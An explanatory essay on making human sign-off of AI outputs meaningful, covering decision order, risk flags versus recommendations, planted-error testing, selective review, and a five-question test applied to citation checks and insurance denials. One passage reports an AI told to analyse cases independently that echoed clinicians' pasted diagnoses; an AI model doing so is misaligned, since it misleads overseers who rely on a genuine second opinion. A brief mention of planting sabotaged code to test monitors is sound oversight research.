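Asking professionals to record their own view before they see the AI's is the best-studied way to reduce its influence. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, so they accepted less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and they took no longer over the task than the others.

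In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after deciding for themselves, but deciding first had no clear overall advantage. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, against 82 per cent for those who saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did about nine points better.

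One reason may be that the AI copied the clinicians. Those who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. A hospital could prevent this by withholding the clinician's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

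*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the overall effect of the order on decisions as "not entirely clear". Deciding before seeing the program's answer makes most sense when the professional is about as good as the program or when following a wrong answer would be especially harmful, and less sense when the program is much better.

Being more suspicious of AI isn't enough either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. They had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI. The final results were still less accurate when the AI read first, probably because it had raised more false alarms.

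### Showing a prediction instead of a recommendation

In the insulin example, the program could estimate the patient's risk of complications with and without insulin, without advising the doctor to start it. The doctor would then have to weigh those risks against the patient's wishes. Green considers this kind of design promising.

A sign-off requirement may work better when the AI flags risks instead of recommending actions. The best evidence for this comes from a 2022 experiment by Hammaad Adam and colleagues, in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI recommended an action, participants called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence, its bias did not affect their decisions.

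But predictions can also distort judgment. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions that Green cites, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors. And if the insulin program's estimate is wrong for patients of one ethnic background, it will still be wrong after the recommendation is removed.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An employer can plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers run a similar test, planting flaws such as sabotaged code and counting how many get past both automated monitors and staff.

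*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias is hard to prove in real work because often nobody knows the right answer. Testers who plant errors do know the right answer in those cases. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. If a radiologist catches 30 out of 50, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent. If ten radiologists together catch 300 out of 500, the range narrows to roughly 56 to 64 per cent. A hospital can therefore judge its review process much more reliably than it can judge one radiologist.

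Planted errors must also resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. A test that used only false statements would therefore have made the reviewers look better than they were. Testers should also count false alarms, which Litvak did not do.

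A hospital that plants errors to test its reviewers must remove each one before it reaches a patient's record. It may also hesitate to run such tests, because a patient's lawyer could ask for the results. If the law required testing, a hospital could not legally avoid that risk by skipping the tests.

### Reviewing only selected cases

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose a program flags the 200 least certain of its 1,000 reports, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. A radiologist who spends five times as long on each flagged report might catch 80 per cent of those 15 errors, leaving 8 of the 20. Checking all 1,000 reports quickly and catching 60 per cent of the errors would take the same total time and also leave 8. But if the flagged reports contained only 8 of the errors, the slower review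 would leave about 14.

Reviewing only flagged cases fails badly when the program is confidently wrong, because nobody looks at those cases. It can also wear reviewers out. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried guns past AI scanners into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff searched the people the scanners flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have left the staff tired and less inclined to believe the scanners.

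Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases would show how many errors the flagging misses. Professionals shouldn't have to sign off on cases they never see, since the AI handles those without human review.

### A practical test

These designs suggest five questions to ask about any sign-off requirement:

1. **Time:** Can a competent person do the necessary check in the time the employer allows?
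2. **Information:** Does the reviewer see the underlying evidence as well as the output?
3. **Skill:** Could the reviewer recognise an error without the program's help?
4. **Authority:** Can the reviewer change or refuse the output without being penalised for it?
5. **Measured performance:** Has anyone tested how many errors reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they spoil?

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with the EU's rules, ranging from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor could answer the first four questions largely from a checklist, but would need an experiment or planted errors to answer the fifth. The fifth question is essential because trained doctors with plenty of time have still accepted wrong advice.

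How high the catch rate must be depends on how often reviewers spoil correct outputs. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, reviewers correct a share *c* of those, and they wrongly change a share *s* of the correct ones, then review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. With 2 per cent of outputs wrong and a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewers must spoil fewer than about 1.2 per cent of correct outputs. With 0.5 per cent wrong and a catch rate of 30 per cent, the limit is 0.15 per cent, or about one in 660. (This counts all errors equally, so review could still be worthwhile if it caught the most harmful ones.)

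The test gives very different results for a lawyer checking that cited cases exist and a physician approving insurance denials in bulk, as patients allege happened at Cigna:

| Question | Lawyer checking citations | Physician approving denials in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute per citation is enough | Seconds per claim are not enough |
| Information | A legal database shows whether the case exists | The patient's file stays closed |
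| Skill | Ordinary legal training is enough | Medical training is of little use without the file |
| Authority | Can delete the citation or refuse to sign | Can refuse on paper, but may fall behind a quota |
| Measured performance | Seldom measured, but easy to test with invented cases | Seldom measured, and few patients appeal |

A lawyer has everything needed to check that cited cases exist, so the main risk is that the lawyer won't do it. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which invented citations got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them. Court sanctions make sense for this failure. They make less sense when the lawyer must also confirm that each case supports the argument, and the firm allows one hour for a check that takes more than four.

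Threatening the physician with penalties would do little good while claims arrive in batches and the physician doesn't see the files. The insurer would have to show the physician the file for each proposed denial and allow perhaps four minutes to read it, so a batch of 50 would take over three hours. It could also include some claims it knows are valid and count how many the physician denies. The power to reject a proposed denial would be enough authority for this job, because the insurer then pays the claim.

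If an insurer decides that a claim for a cheap blood test isn't worth four minutes of a doctor's time, it could pay such claims automatically. Where the law allows, it could instead let the software deny them in the company's own name, without a doctor's signature, as long as it provides an easy appeal and regular audits.
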